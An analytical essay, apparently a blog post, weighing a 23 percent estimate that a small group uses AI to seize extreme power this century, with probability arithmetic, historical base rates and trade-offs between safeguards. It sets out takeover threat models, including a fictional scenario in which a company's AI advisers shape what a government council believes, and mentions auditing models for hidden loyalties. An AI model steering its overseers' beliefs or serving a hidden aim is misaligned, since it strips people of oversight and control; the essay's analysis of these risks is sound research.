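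nonplus describes the numbers as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model, which itself runs on more detailed gut estimates. The model therefore adds no new observations, but it can expose judgements that don't fit together. Suppose someone feels that a route has a 20 percent chance, then lists five things that all have to happen and gives each a 60 percent chance. Together they imply only 8 percent (0.6^5), so at least one of the judgements has to change.

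Small errors in the probability of each step also compound quickly. At 70 percent per step the answer would be 17 percent, and at 50 percent it would be 3 percent. People who multiply steps may also forget that each success can make the next one easier. A president who already commanded a loyal robot army, for example, would find the courts a much smaller obstacle. These uncertainties justify the post's wide ranges.

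### Why most of the risk involves a head of government

The largest two routes in the post are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Company leaders' routes add up to only about 8 percent. The three kinds of contender start from very different positions:

| Contender | Already has | Who could still refuse or resist |
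|---|---|---|
| An autocrat whose country takes the lead in AI | A state with few checks | Foreign governments, chip suppliers, the autocrat's own allies |
| A democratic leader allied with a top AI company | Lawful command and the best AI | Courts, legislators, officers, company staff, rival companies |
| A company leader acting alone | The best AI | The company's own government, and everyone it can call on |

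**An autocracy takes the lead.** An autocrat already holds the kind of power at home that Fujimori and Yoon tried to seize. The Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party began its current term in 2022 with 24 members, just below the definition's threshold of 25 people. If China came to dominate the world under its existing system, the outcome might therefore meet the definition without anyone seizing power in Beijing.

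The difficult part would be overcoming other countries. Chinese developers were some months behind the American leaders in late 2026, and a Taiwanese company made most of the world's advanced chips. But the estimate covers the rest of the century, which leaves a lot of time to catch up. Whoever held the lead would also have to turn it into control over other countries, some of which have nuclear weapons and could threaten to use them while they still could. That seems harder than building the better model, and it would probably take a very large technical advantage.

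The ruler's own allies are also an obstacle, at least at first, because in what Svolik calls a contested autocracy they can still remove a leader who takes too much. AI could weaken that threat by doing the allies' work, and the number of people in control might then shrink from 24 to one.

**A democratic leader and a company join forces.** The leader has lawful authority and the company has the technology, so each can restrain the other when they disagree. The Pentagon could not make Anthropic accept its terms in February 2026, and Anthropic could not keep its products on sale against the government's wishes in June. If a president and a chief executive wanted the same thing, neither would restrain the other. The company's AI could replace officials and soldiers who might refuse, and the president could make its deployment look like ordinary procurement.

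A scenario that Rose Hadshar wrote for 80,000 Hours shows how such an alliance could form without anyone plotting it. Apex AI, a fictional American company, automates its own research in 2029. Chinese competitors are only months behind, so the US government merges all American AI development under a classified council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's models predict economic collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could openly take control of the council, but they already get every decision they want.

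The story is deliberately stylised, but it shows two things that a list of separate routes can hide. The two largest routes are connected, because fear of a foreign autocracy produces the alliance at home. The head of government may also turn out to be the junior partner, and the alliance can end with a company in control, because whoever supplies the advisers can influence what the council believes.

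The obstacles are a democracy's ordinary defences. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post by a member of the research group EuroSafeAI, argues that democracies prevent coups more through legitimacy, professional norms and the number of people who can veto a decision than by dividing their armed forces. But the post points out that all three defences depend on a plotter needing many people to cooperate. An alliance between a president and an AI company is the arrangement most likely to remove that need.

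**A company leader acts alone.** According to nonplus, the total for company leaders is low mostly because the home government can notice when a company is growing too strong and step in. Anthropic's experience in June supports the claim that a government can step in. It is less certain that the government would notice, since a company that automated its research might be able to hide how far ahead it was.

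That explanation implies that the 8 percent excludes alliances with a head of government. If so, about 15 of the 23 points come from everyone else, chiefly autocrats and elected leaders. This fits the historical record better than the popular image of a takeover by a technology billionaire, because people already in office have usually needed the least additional help to seize power.

### Removing the conditions

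Someone who wants to know how worried to be also needs the probability of the two conditions. Suppose that superintelligence has a 70 percent chance of arriving this century and that, if it does, developers have a 60 percent chance of solving alignment. The contribution is then 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.23, or about 10 percent. Other inputs give very different answers:

| Chance of superintelligence | Alignment solved: 30% | Alignment solved: 60% | Alignment solved: 90% |
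|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5% | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| 70% | 4.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| 90% | 6.2% | 12.4% | 18.6% |

The 23 percent is also uncertain. With the middle inputs, replacing it with 10 percent gives a result of 4 percent, and 40 percent gives 17 percent. So reasonable people could accept the structure of the argument and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of five or more.

Expert opinion doesn't narrow the first input much. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. In the same survey, they gave the same odds that all human occupations could be automated by 2116. The first answer suggests that AI will very probably match people this century, while the second suggests a chance slightly below half. The researchers answered in 2023, before most of the progress that might have changed their minds, and they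 were asked about matching people, which is a lower standard than superintelligence.

The figure of about 10 percent also covers only part of the total risk, because a small group might take control even if one of the conditions failed. It might succeed with AI weaker than superintelligence, or with AI that was not fully aligned, though it could then lose control to its own systems. If the group's chance of success were 1 percent without superintelligence and 5 percent with superintelligence but unsolved alignment, the total would rise from about 10 to 11 percent.

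The table implies that progress in safety research could make it more likely that a few people take control. At a 70 percent chance of superintelligence, raising the chance of solving alignment from 60 to 90 percent adds almost 5 percentage points to that risk, because their AI would do what they wanted. It also cuts the chance of superintelligence that nobody can reliably control from 28 to 7 percent. That is a good trade on these numbers, but takeover by people would make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

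### What history can and can't tell us

The obvious objection to the 23 percent estimate is that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Suppose that rich democracies have governed for a combined 2,000 years since 1950 without one falling. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for events that have not yet happened, adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success. That gives a rough annual risk of 1 in 2,002, or about a 4 percent chance that any particular rich democracy falls by 2100.

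Counting Turkey as a democracy that fell would nearly double that estimate, to about 7 percent. The EuroSafeAI post cites Turkey as a reason to doubt that Przeworski's wealth threshold still holds. Turkey's elected government weakened the checks on its own power, so the case is more relevant to an alliance between a president and a company than a military revolt would be.

Even the higher figure covers only one country losing its democracy. That country would also have to lead in AI and then dominate the others. An estimate near 23 percent therefore depends on AI raising the odds several-fold, or on risk from autocracies, to which the record of democratic survival doesn't apply.

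*Is democracy a fad?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on a much longer historical record. Nearly all states were dictatorships until the past couple of centuries, and democracy in ancient Greece disappeared after a couple of centuries. The essay argues that if economic changes caused democracy to spread, widespread automation could reverse those changes, and it predicts that democracy will probably recede within the next several centuries.

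The two records differ because they come from different economies. Rich democracies since 1950 have all needed educated workers, taxpayers and recruits. Most earlier states needed peasants and soldiers but rarely let them vote, so a state's need for its people was not enough to produce democracy, though democracy may not last without it. The recent record is the better guide for the next few years, while people still do most work, but it will become less reliable as AI takes over more of that work.

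### Overlapping routes and one person's judgement

Adding up the routes is correct if each figure is the chance that a particular group ends up in control, because only one can. But some outcomes could fit more than one route. Apex's executives could count as partners in an alliance or as company leaders who got past their government, and counting them as both would overstate the total. If the 15 and 8 points were the chances of two independent events, the chance of at least one would be 21.8 percent (1 − 0.85 × 0.92), only slightly less than the 23 percent from adding them. The overlap would matter more if most of the company routes were the same events as the alliances, in which case the total could be as low as 15 percent.

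Shared causes matter more than overlap. Very fast progress would help every contender, since it would make leads larger and give courts and voters less time to respond. Davidson puts the chance of such an acceleration at 40 percent. If the risk were 50 percent with the acceleration and 5 percent without it, the average would be 23 percent (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 5). The actual risk would be one or the other, so evidence about the speed of AI research would be more useful than another decade of coup statistics.

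The estimate also rests on one person's judgement, and nobody can check their record on such questions because this one has never come up before. A panel would help somewhat, mainly by showing how much informed people disagree. But most people who have thought hard about these routes have read the same few reports, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

Few other published estimates exist. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another LessWrong post, puts the probability that the current course leads by default to stable autocracy above 50 percent. Its simulation suggests that, under its basic assumptions, the time to prevent this runs out around 2027. The post includes a warning that it is probably wrong in specific ways. Its estimate is not directly comparable with the 23 percent, because a stable autocracy could have hundreds of people at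 the top, and because "by default" describes what happens if nobody changes course, whereas the 23 percent presumably allows for people trying to stop it.

Carvalho, by contrast, treats the collapse of democratic institutions through AI as a tail risk. No one has the data to settle this large disagreement. I take the 23 percent figure to show only that someone who studied the routes carefully thought the danger was neither remote nor the most likely outcome.

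### Could power stay distributed by default?

80,000 Hours notes that preventing extreme concentration of power is in the interests of almost everyone, including most of the people who are powerful today. Generals, judges, billionaires and foreign governments could oppose a small group's bid for power out of self-interest, even if they did not care about democracy.

Technology could help them. AI research might not speed up dramatically when AI does it, or the speedup might end soon enough for others to catch up. Progress could start to depend less on enormous training runs and more on the computing power a model uses to answer, which might let more companies compete at the frontier. Competition would then give ordinary customers models nearly as good as anyone's. AI could also make governments easier to inspect and help large numbers of people work out what they want collectively.

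Hadshar accepts that all this is possible but doubts that existing institutions will adapt in time. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and that a group with a vast AI workforce might bypass them. For example, if AI progressed at nine times the recent rate throughout a four-year presidential term, voters would get one chance to respond to 36 years' worth of progress.

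Open models offer less protection against a seizure of power than they seem to. The EuroSafeAI post notes that anyone can download such a model, but running AI on a large scale still takes chips and data centres, which a few companies control. A million citizens with good chatbots would be weaker than a government with a million coordinated agents.

People also have to recognise a danger before they can resist it. In a scenario Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, elections continue and voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most. People accept this because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everybody else believes. No troops march into the capital, so there is no obvious moment to call a strike.

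Each powerful person would most like to prevent a takeover by somebody else, but may be content to join one that looks certain to succeed, which weakens the common interest in resisting. The alliance between a head of government and a company needs only a few powerful people to change sides. Singh's officers behaved in much the same way, wanting above all to end up with the winners.

I find the case for distribution persuasive as long as several developers stay closely matched and institutions still run on human labour, as was true in 2026. It applies much less once both have changed.

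### When a safeguard helps another contender

A measure that weakens one contender can strengthen another. Suppose a government gained broad powers to license, inspect and shut down AI companies, and this halved the 8 percent risk from company leaders, a cut of 4 percentage points. But the executive would hold those powers, and most of the other 15 points of risk involve heads of government. If the new powers raised those 15 points by more than about 27 percent (4 ÷ 15), a takeover would become more likely overall.

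The same problem arises between countries. Strict limits on AI in democracies might prevent a president and a company from allying to seize power, but autocracies that ignored the limits could overtake the democracies. Pooling all American AI development to stay ahead of China would reduce the foreign risk but increase the domestic one. Even minimising the total risk of a takeover isn't always the right goal, because a takeover by one contender could be much worse than a takeover by another, and people will disagree about which would be worse.

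In a profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but advises most people to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could do harm. Hadshar sees more promise in technical measures that stop anyone from training AI to serve their own interests, such as auditing models for hidden aims and maintaining strong security inside AI companies.

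Such measures are less likely to backfire because they obstruct a president, a chief executive and a foreign spy alike. Auditors can check a model for secret loyalties without knowing in advance whom it might serve. But Hadshar warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that became inconvenient, and an audit in California would not stop an autocrat whose own engineers build the models. To guard against that route, democracies would need either to keep their lead or to reach an agreement that each side could verify, though a race to keep the lead created the council in Hadshar's scenario.
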